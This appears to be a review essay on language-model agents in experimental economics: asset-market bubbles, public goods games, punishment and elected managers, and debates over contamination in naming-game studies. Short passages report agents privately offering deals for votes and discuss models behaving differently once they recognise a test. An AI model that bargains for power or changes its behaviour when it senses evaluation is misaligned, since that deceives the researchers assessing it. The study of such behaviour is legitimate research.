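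The two OLMO models fit this account, since the "Think" version always produced bubbles and the "Instruct" version never did. But the two R1 models also reason before they answer, and neither produced bubbles. In the simpler trading game of Cartea and colleagues, more reasoning reduced speculation. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on which pricing method the model arrives at. A model that arrives at 3 / 0.05 stabilizes the market, while one that fits a curve to the last six prices destabilizes it.

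### The same six models, fifty different markets

Saxena and colleagues created a mixed market by giving each of the six seats to a different model. Each model had behaved consistently when trading only with its own copies. Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think always formed bubbles, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Gemma3-27B never did but made biased forecasts, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or near 60.

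When the models traded together, the results were unpredictable. Of 50 runs that differed only in their random draws, 26 had a bubble. The large price swings came in the first half of the run in 15 of these, only in the second half in 6, and throughout in 5. Stopping after 25 periods would have missed the 6 late bubbles, because those markets were fairly calm until then. Of the other 24 runs, 15 stayed calm throughout and 9 had smaller fluctuations.

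Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, did not make the market predictable. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in 7 of 17 at 0.7. No late bubbles appeared at these lower temperatures, so late bubbles may occur only with more randomness.

The payment rule helps explain how two models could pull four others into a bubble. Suppose four agents forecast 100 and two forecast 60. The average is 86.7 and the price is 85.4, so every agent misses by more than 7 points and earns nothing. The two agents at 60 have correctly valued the share but still have a reason to raise their forecasts, just as the other four have a reason to lower theirs. Which group adjusts first can depend on a few early random differences.

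The newer models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, did raise their forecasts. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have gone above about 657, even with the other four models forecasting the 1,000 limit. Saxena and colleagues calculate a similar ceiling and saw prices well above it.

Groups of people can be just as hard to predict. In *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2018) ran 13 groups of six people in nearly the same design, adding occasional messages that experts considered the market overvalued or undervalued. Five groups were stable and others had very large bubbles. Human groups are always mixed, so the varied outcomes of the mixed AI market may be more lifelike than the uniform results of most single-model markets. Mixing isn't the only source of such variation, because markets with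 only Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in 40 percent of runs.

Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they found this unpredictability in only one combination of models. When they filled five of the six seats with Qwen3-14B, every run had a bubble.

### One newcomer among five trend followers

Those lopsided markets make it easier to see how a single agent behaves. The sixth agent was either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini. Both began by forecasting the fundamental value of 60, then switched to following the trend when this earned them little. Switching was sensible, because 60 is a bad forecast when the other five agents are pushing the price toward 1,000.

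| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Average points of each Qwen3-14B agent | Periods to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini-3-Flash soon began to base its forecasts on what it predicted the other agents would forecast. It earned more than the agents around it, and the bubbles became sharper, mainly because they collapsed faster; the time they took to rise differed by only half a period. Gemini's reasoning sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in its prompt, so prior knowledge of the experiment may have helped. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the fundamental value for longer before following the trend. This slowed the bubbles, and it earned less than the agents around it.

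Saxena and colleagues write that advanced models can exploit simpler ones. The payment rule doesn't really support the word "exploit", because each agent's points depend only on the accuracy of its own forecasts and aren't taken from other agents. The Qwen3-14B agents earned 18 fewer points per period alongside Gemini-3-Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini, a modest difference. A good forecast of a rising price also doesn't guarantee that a trader would have sold in time. The incentive is still worrying, because an owner who compared the two models' earnings would choose Gemini-3-Flash, which would make the market less stable.

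The most important result for evaluating models is that these two looked almost the same when each traded only with its own copies. Both kept the price at about 60, yet in mixed markets one made bubbles more severe and the other made them milder. A model's behavior among its own copies therefore does not predict its behavior among other models. Testing every mix is impractical, because 15 models can fill six seats in 38,760 combinations. A more practical test would put each new model beside five copies of a fixed model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3-14B, and vary the number of copies to find out when the new model stops trading on the fundamental value.

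Such a test also needs a run in which a simple program that always forecasts 60 takes the sixth seat. Any forecaster who stays at 60 slows a bubble somewhat, so comparing the model with this program would show how much the model's switch to trend following adds. Bao and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment that used similar programs alongside people. Computer traders that held to the fundamental value, together with an upper limit of 100 on forecasts, prevented large bubbles.

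### Do better models make the same mistakes?

If mixing models can cause trouble, a market where all the agents behave alike might seem safer. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the main argument against this. They divide each trader's action into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. If the remainders of different traders are unrelated, they cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, part of them never does. With N traders, a variance of σ² for each remainder and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder is

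(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

As more traders join, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term, ρσ², at 0.010. The variance is then about 0.011 with eight traders and 0.010 with a thousand. If the traders were independent, eight would be enough to bring it below 0.003.

To find out which models act alike, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analyst opinions. They removed the part of each model's actions that the price gap explained and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs. Pairs with higher scores on general capability tests were more correlated, and these scores explained roughly half of the variation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. They conclude that buying models from several companies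 doesn't address the main cause of correlated behavior.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company, far too few to rule out a company effect. The 21 pairs also overlap, since every model appears in six of them, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are. Part of the link with capability could come from noise. If a weaker model answers more erratically, its actions will correlate less with those of the other models, however much it has in common with them. The remainders also aren't all mistakes, since a trader may be right to take analysts' opinions into account, and two good traders would then agree for good reasons.

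Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which one model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each agent received an imperfect signal of it. The price stayed closer to the value as the model replaced more of the random traders, so acting alike is an advantage when all the agents have good information. With no random traders left, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, did best because it placed larger orders when the price was wrong.

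Then the researchers added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, claiming that the signal overstated the value by 25 to 30 percent. If the signal is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that believes the comments estimates the value at 96 or less and sells when it should buy. With only AI traders in the market, the error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

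This is good evidence that false information shared by all agents can turn them from a stabilizing force into a harmful one. It is weaker evidence that capability is the cause, because only three models took part, with three runs per condition. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so agents that did so were partly obeying an instruction. No market contained more than one AI model, so these results cannot show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false information better.

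### Uniform or diverse?

The two studies seem to support opposite recommendations. In Ross and colleagues' simulations, the danger is that all the agents make the same mistake and none takes the other side of the trade. In Saxena and colleagues' mixed market, differences between the agents led to bubbles that some of them would never have formed alone.

The effect of mixing models there depended on which single-model market was used for comparison. Bubbles formed in 52 percent of runs with mixed models, compared with 100 percent with only Qwen3-14B agents and none with only Gemini-3-Flash agents. Averaged across the six models, single-model markets produced bubbles a third of the time. The mixed market was therefore less stable than the average single-model market, by more than chance would easily explain in 50 runs.

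Diversity makes errors cancel out only if the agents keep their differences. In a forecasting market, every agent sees the price that the others helped to set and adjusts to it, so errors that start out independent become related. Saxena and colleagues measured this by splitting the forecast errors in the mixed market into the part that came from disagreement among the agents and the part that came from the group's average being wrong. The error in the average made up 41 percent, even though no two agents ran on the same model. Similarly, larger human groups didn't escape bubbles, because their members had all started to follow the same trend.

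How well a mix of models protects a market therefore depends on where the error comes from. Mixing should help against a quirk that only one model has. Ross and colleagues' equations imply that it should do little against false news that every agent reads, because in them mixing removes the correlation due to a shared model but not the correlation due to a shared environment. Mixing helps against trend following only if some agents keep trading on the fundamental value while they lose money by doing so, and neither of the newer models that Saxena and colleagues tested did this.

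A uniform market has the practical advantage that testing can reveal what it will do. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash, for example, forecast 60 in every period of every run. But nobody can count on a market staying uniform, because a single owner can make it mixed by switching to another model. The two kinds of danger can also occur together. Feeding the false comments to the six-model forecasting market would show whether a diverse group resists a shared error or builds a bubble on it, but neither team has tried this.

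## Do AI agents contribute to a public good?

People who pursue their own profit in a double auction usually produce a good result for the whole market, but the same motive leaves everyone worse off in a public goods game. The public goods game tests whether agents will give something up for the group, and whether they keep doing so once they see what the others give.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of member i as

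πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Each member starts a round with y tokens and contributes gᵢ of them to a shared project, and every token in the project returns a tokens to each of the n members. In the standard version, with four members, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, contributing one more token changes the giver's own payoff by −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and the group's total by −1 + 4 × 0.4 = +0.6. If everyone contributes all their tokens, each member ends the round with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A member who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

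Repeating the game should not lead selfish players to contribute if they know when it ends, by the same backward reasoning that rules out overpaying for a share in a market with a known last period.

### What people do

People give far more than this at first. Fehr and Gächter summarize 12 earlier experiments in which people contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of their tokens in the first rounds. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

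The usual explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, meaning that people contribute if others do. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to the many people who want to give somewhat less than the others. If each member gives 80% of what the others averaged in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round falls to 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth, even though nobody is completely selfish.

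In Fehr and Gächter's own experiment, which was published in 2000 and became a standard reference, people could also punish one another. After seeing the contributions, each member could pay to cut another's earnings by 10 percent per punishment point. In theory the option changes nothing, because a selfish person would not pay to punish. Ten groups played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. On average, members gave 18.2 tokens in the final round with punishment and 3.2 in the final round without it.

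Adding or removing punishment changed contributions immediately. Groups whose contributions had declined gave more in the first round with punishment than they had in their very first round, and groups that lost the option to punish cut their contributions at once. People mostly punished free riders. In these groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of their earnings.

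### AI groups that start like people and don't decline

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the four-player game for ten rounds with groups of identical agents. The table shows the results, converted into tokens, for the 11 models with enough data. All are fairly small models that anyone can download, and each had 30 runs.

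| Players | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Program imitating conditional cooperators | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| Phi3-mini | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 15.6 |
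| Llama3.1-8B | 11.0 | 19.4 |

Eight models started within two tokens of the average human contribution, but none ended that close to it. Seven models contributed more as the game went on, three never changed their contributions, and only Qwen3-32B, which started low, contributed less. The program that imitates conditional cooperators also reduced its contributions in the same environment, so the set-up doesn't prevent a decline.

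The first-round match with human groups may mean little, because half is an obvious number to choose. Qwen3-14B's groups gave exactly half in both the first and the last round, with no visible variation between runs, whereas human groups average about half because some people give a lot and others little.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also found that contributions did not decline on average in one model family, Qwen 2.5, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, randomness of the answers, wording and other settings, and compared the results with data from 96 people in St. Gallen. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on size. Contributions did decline in a few combinations, all with the 3-billion-parameter model under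 competitive wording, but never as fast as people's.

The agents also seemed to ignore the end of the game. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one, but it kept giving its usual amount in all but one setting when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that the agents are "static", meaning that the kind of game sets their level of strategic reasoning and they keep to it, without working backward from the end or revising what they expect of others. Teo reports that Affonso compared 25 models, including more capable ones, and found that cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end. Failing to respond to the final round may therefore be a limitation of small models.

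### Do reasoning models free-ride?

More capable models might therefore behave more like the selfish players of theory. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of seven identical agents over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed members to reward or punish each other, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members, so with all seven agents in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Each agent then received another 20 tokens. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, an agent could spend each of these tokens to give another member one token or to take three away. The prompt gave the agents the rules but no goal.

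The last column of the table shows what the agents would have earned on average if nobody had punished, which is 40 + 0.6c for an average contribution of c.

| Model | Average contribution | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round | Earnings without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
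| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

The four conventional models all gave more than the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. People in the original experiment gave 18.3 tokens, close to the amount Llama-3.3-70B gave. Groups of o1-mini agents started to cooperate, but their contributions then collapsed to zero, and the agents gave explanations such as "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff."

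This is good evidence that o1-mini free-rides, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differ from the conventional ones in other ways too. O3-mini allows a cleaner comparison because its reasoning effort can be adjusted. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from a single run. However, more reasoning made its groups poorer. At high effort, the agents punished each other so much that they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

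All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the study cannot tell us how current reasoning models behave.

### What lies behind a declining curve

O1-mini's collapse resembles the human decline, but its agents' explanations sound like textbook self-interest, while most people seem to be reacting to one another. A curve of average contributions is not enough to tell the two apart. For example, averages of 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1 tokens could come from conditional cooperators who give four fifths of what the others gave in the previous round, or from agents who give a fifth less every round whatever the others do. They could also come from a large mixed population in which half the agents start by giving all 20 tokens, the rest never give anything, and each round a fifth of the remaining givers stop for good at a time set in advance.

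The difference matters as soon as anything changes. If one member leaves and a generous one joins, conditional cooperators will give more and the other two populations will carry on as before. Several treatments can separate them:

| Treatment | Conditional cooperators | Fixed habit | Mix of fixed types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners are programs that always give 20 | Give 16 every round | Decline as before | Each stops at its usual time |
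| Restart that erases the history but keeps the round number | Return to 10 | Decline as before | Each stops at its usual time |
| Ask what the agent would give for each possible average of the others | Answers rise with the average | Answers stay flat | Answers stay flat, at levels that differ between agents |

The restart works better with AI agents than with people because the program can remove the earlier rounds from the prompt, whereas people remember them. None of the studies discussed here appears to have tried it.

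Teo elicited contribution schedules from the agents, as economists had done with people. The prompt stated what the other members gave on average, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of two, and the agent answered 20 times for each amount. For each extra token the others gave on average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34 and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. The human range is 0.5 to 0.7, so the largest model looks like a conditional cooperator when asked directly. However, its contributions do not fall when it plays the game.

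Teo takes this to mean that the model has the right response but does not apply it from round to round. The slope alone doesn't prove that. Suppose every agent gives b + s × m when the others average m. The group then settles where the contribution equals the average, at

m = b / (1 − s).

With s = 0.6 and b = 4, that level is 10 tokens, and a group that starts at 10 stays there even if every agent adjusts perfectly in every round. With the same slope and b = 0.5, the group declines toward 1.25. The amount an agent gives when the others give nothing (b) therefore matters as much as the slope. Simulating the game with the complete schedules would show whether the agents fail to adjust or have a more generous schedule than people.

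Changing the return on a contribution tests whether agents consider how much they lose by giving. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) did this by extending FAIRGAME, a program for running games between language models. Three agents each decided whether to contribute 10 tokens or keep them in each of ten rounds, and they knew how many rounds there would be. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared it equally, so contributing left an agent 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 tokens worse off than keeping its tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all contributed more often when they lost less by doing so, which a fixed habit would not explain.

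These agents also behaved more like people over time. About 40 to 60 percent contributed in the early rounds, and far fewer did at the end. Contributions fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English. The agents may have been reacting to free riders or preparing for the known last round, and these results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### When the group matches and its members don't

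*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that compares large AI and human groups person by person. It used AI agents to rebuild an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma, a relative of the public goods game, on a network. In one version, 625 players sat on a grid with four neighbors each. Each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all of its neighbors or to defect against all of them. A cooperator earned 7 points from each neighbor who cooperated, a defector earned 10, and neither earned anything from a neighbor who defected. Defecting therefore earned a player 3 extra points for every cooperating neighbor, at those neighbors' expense.

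Nine downloadable models cooperated at very different levels. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. In groups of Llama 4 agents, cooperation declined early and then stabilized, as it does in human groups. Some of this agreement comes from choosing the closest of nine models, so it would be more convincing if it also held in a second human experiment that wasn't used to choose the model.

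On the grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average and Llama 4's agents in 29 percent. Individual people varied much more than individual agents, with some cooperating most of the time and others hardly ever. The standard deviation was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents.

On a second network, in which players had between 2 and 16 neighbors, the spread was 16 points for people and 15 for agents. The human spread had barely changed from the grid, but the agents' spread had doubled. Much of the agents' variety probably came from their different positions in the network, whereas people differed even when their positions were the same. A simulated population of identical coin-flippers, each cooperating at the average human rate, matched the distribution of individual human behavior better than Llama 4 did on this network.

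The agents also followed different rules from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had just done so, though the pattern differed depending on whether they themselves had cooperated or defected. Llama 4 agents often responded more strongly to their neighbors than people did, and on the grid, agents that had defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made individual behavior more like people's in three of four settings, but the agents' rules still did not match those people followed.

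The agents' uniformity is a serious problem for predicting human behavior, even where their average is right. For example, a policy that works by encouraging the least cooperative people would have almost no one to influence in a group where all agents are alike. If the aim is instead to evaluate the model, the uniformity is simply a finding about Llama 4.

### Punishment, messages and managers

Punishment restored cooperation in human groups. Bin Tareaf added it to the four-player game by letting each agent pay one point to take three from another. This significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with comparable data, by up to 10.6 tokens. In the typical model, agents punished in nearly every run, and contributions dropped furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Teo found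 that the option to punish had no effect on Qwen 2.5 and that agents punished contributors.

The models and the people had different starting points, which may explain why these results look like the reverse of the human ones. Punishment helped people whose contributions had collapsed. Without punishment, most of Bin Tareaf's models were still giving between half and all of their tokens in the last round, and some had almost no room to improve. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions collapsed, so it is the closest counterpart to the human experiment.

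In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, every model gave more rewards than punishments. By contrast, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. GPT-4o almost never punished and kept nearly everything its contributions had earned.

Letting agents talk can increase the losses from punishment. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a ten-round game together with punishment. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the tokens available, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Higher contributions alone would have increased the group's earnings, so punishment must have caused the drop. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

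With a multiplier of 4.0, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent, and earnings rose slightly. Madmoun and Lahlou present this as the high-stakes version of the game, but it contains no dilemma for messages to help resolve. When four players share the pool equally, each gets back one token for every token they contribute, so they lose nothing by contributing.

Their other experiment shows that lessons from earlier games can reduce cooperation. Some groups first played simpler games, several of which reward defection, and then received lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had drawn from the results. They earned 27 percent less in the public goods game than groups that started fresh. When the researchers kept the same sequence of games but replaced the lessons with generic advice, groups earned more than those that started fresh. The drop therefore came from the written lessons, which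 is a reason for caution with agents that keep notes from one task to the next.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the group a manager that saw every contribution and could spend tokens on rewards and punishments. In some versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds. Five agents played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.32. The study includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, the newest model in any of these experiments. No published public goods experiment appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

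Without a manager or messages, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed about 10 tokens on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12, DeepSeek V3 about 8, Grok 3 1.5, and Qwen Plus none. With a manager, the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything rose from 16 to 100 percent for Grok 3 and from zero to between 56 and 76 percent for Qwen Plus. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish.

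The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of managers, because the managed groups could also send messages and the unmanaged groups could not. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone brought the contribution rate to 95 percent for Grok 3 and 62 percent for Qwen Plus. By this measure, managers therefore added little beyond the effect of messages. The measure can also overstate cooperation, since it counts an agent that gives one token the same as one that gives 20.

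The figures are unstable. Seyedin and colleagues ran the version without managers or messages in two of their experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent of decisions in one but 55.5 percent in the other. With five trials per version and no published margins of error, only the largest differences are safe to interpret.

Mixed groups were more cooperative than their least cooperative members. With an elected manager, every combination of five different models reached a contribution rate of 99 to 100 percent, and Qwen Plus gave 19 tokens on average. Without a manager, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen Plus agent stayed at 99.5 percent for 20 rounds, which would be impossible if Qwen Plus had refused to contribute. But in groups that contained both Qwen Plus and Grok 3, the contributions of those two models drifted toward zero. So Qwen Plus does not free ride in every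 group, although the messages could explain its change as well as the other agents' example could.

Groups of identical agents never replaced their first manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues compare this to leaders who entrench themselves in power. A simpler explanation is that voters had little reason to replace a manager when nearly everyone was already contributing. More worryingly, when the manager's job came with 5 extra tokens per round, the number of models whose agents privately offered deals for votes rose from two to five. GPT-4o was the only model whose agents did not.

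### Is free riding a failure?

Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximize their own total earnings. By the standard theory, Qwen Plus followed this instruction by giving nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from it by giving half. Yet five Claude agents who gave 10 tokens each earned 26 apiece per round, while the five Qwen agents earned 20 apiece. A Claude agent could have earned 32.8 in a single round by keeping everything while the other four still gave 10.

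Whether Claude disobeyed depends on how the other players would have responded if it had not contributed. If they would have stopped giving, contributing was a sensible way to protect its own later earnings. But Claude lost 6.8 tokens every round if they would have kept giving anyway. Scripted partners would settle the question, because the experimenter could make them forgiving in one version and unforgiving in another.

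Changing the instructions can completely change how much agents contribute. When Huynh and colleagues gave agents a selfish personality, contributions dropped to about 2 percent of decisions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1 percent for Mistral Large and zero for GPT-4o. Other prompts encourage contributing. The one in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) reminds agents that the group earns more when contributions are high and that everyone ends up better off, so high contributions would be weak evidence of a cooperative disposition. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues wrote the strategies into the prompts, telling some agents to always cooperate and punish defectors, so their experiment mainly shows that agents can follow such roles.

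Free riding is clearly a failure when the user asked for the group's benefit or the agent misunderstood the payoffs. It is less clearly a failure when the user asked the agent to maximize its own earnings. A better test would run each model with three instructions (maximize your own earnings, maximize the group's earnings, and no stated goal) and two payoffs, in which each contributed token returns either 0.4 or 1.2 tokens to its contributor. At 1.2, contributing is profitable, so even a selfish agent should give everything, and an agent that keeps its tokens has misunderstood the game. An agent that gives half in all six versions is following a habit instead of responding to the instructions or payoffs.

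The choice of instruction also depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs all four can tell them to maximize the group's earnings and collect 32 tokens from each. If four owners have one agent each, any owner can raise their agent's earnings from 32 to 44 by telling it to free-ride while the others cooperate. The owners then face the same dilemma as the players, even if the model reliably cooperates when told to, because any owner can give it a different instruction.

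## Do models recognize the experiments, and does that spoil the test?

Language models learn from text that includes economics papers and textbooks, so their training data probably includes descriptions, theory or results from many of the experiments that researchers now run on them. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may repeat material from its training data instead of responding to the market or group it is placed in.

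A model can bring three kinds of knowledge to an experiment, and each would distort the results differently:

| What the model knows | Asset market | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| The usual human result | It imitates a bubble and a crash | It starts near half and then gives less |
| The theoretical solution | It names the textbook price | It gives nothing |
| That this is a test | It trades cautiously to look responsible, or recklessly because no money is at stake | It gives a lot to look cooperative, or nothing because the tokens aren't real |

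People usually reach the theoretical price in the double auction, so a model that remembered either the theory or the human results would trade at that price. The LLM version of Smith's market used the reservation prices from the 1962 paper, so an agent that recalled the paper could have traded at $2.00 from the start. But prices in the GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro markets were widely scattered, so that experiment shows little sign of recall.

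Models don't seem to replay human results either. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people were. Small models also contribute steadily to public goods, while people's contributions decline over time. But a model that had learned the theory would be expected to play closer to it, so the review doesn't rule out that models know the theory.

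### A dispute over shared conventions

The most detailed argument about contamination concerns the naming game, in which a group has to settle on a name for something without a leader. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that groups of language models do this spontaneously. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name, such as F or J, from a short list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own past rounds but nothing about the rest of the group. Groups running on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 each settled on one name.

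Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. First, the program cuts both agents' lists down to the matching name after each success, which makes further matches on that name likely whatever the model does. Second, the models may know how such games end. To check this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama models. They asked each model ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge.

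Most models identified the task as a coordination game and said that the best move was to repeat the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. In the published example, GPT-4.1 mentioned the formation of social conventions but did not call the task a naming game. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an outside observer can't tell whether the agents are forming a convention or reproducing what they learned about such games.

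In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended the list-cutting rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also argued that the models' answers undermine the objection. When they asked models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. GPT-4.1 described two players who find a match and then stick to it. Suppose that A and B have agreed on F, while C and D have agreed on J. If all four stuck to their first match, A and C would fail every time they met, and the group would never agree.

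This reply is only partly convincing. The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, so the answers may only reflect that wording, and the most capable models added that the outcome would differ in a population. An agent can also follow the textbook advice without committing to one name permanently. If it repeats a name that worked and reconsiders after a failure, the group can still reach agreement.

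Agents can agree on a name by chance, without reasoning or a shared preference. Suppose that whenever two agents fail to match, one of them, chosen at random, adopts the other's name. The number of agents using F then goes up or down by one with equal probability until everyone or no one uses it. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) raises the possibility that GPT-4o agents can reach agreement by chance.

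De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler version in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. The listening agent saw only its own list of words and a proposed word, and answered yes or no. The prompt mentioned no game, partner or points. Groups of 150 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Phi-3 14B still usually settled on a single word, although Phi-3 at the lowest temperature had about seven words left when its run ended. The models are unlikely to have recognized the experiment, since the prompt did not describe it.

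This doesn't show that the models deserve the credit, though. In the classic naming game, simple programs with no language model and no training data also reach agreement, because of the rule for updating their lists. De Nobili and colleagues express the tendency to agree as

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0,

where π is the probability that a listener says yes to a word already on its list, and φ is the probability that it says yes to a new one. A listener that always answers correctly has π = 1 and φ = 0, which gives 2. One that says yes to everything gets exactly zero, so chance alone decides which word wins. Agreement among the agents is therefore about as weak a sign of social intelligence as high efficiency is in a double auction, where random traders achieve it too.

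Better evidence comes from results that agents would not produce by following the rule or repeating the literature. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups favored some names over others even when their members had shown no preference individually. They also found that a small group of agents committed to a different name could overturn an established one. This second finding is weaker evidence, because researchers had already published such tipping points in human groups, and an agent that keeps failing to match has an obvious reason to switch. But some Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned an established name without any committed agents, because the model had a strong bias toward the other name. A group following a memorized script or the textbook strategy would have kept the established name.

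Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that agreement alone doesn't show whether a convention is new or remembered, though Flint Ashery and colleagues are also right that the models weren't just replaying a known outcome. Their finding looks more like a property of particular models than a human process, so it is more useful for evaluating those models than for studying how people form conventions.

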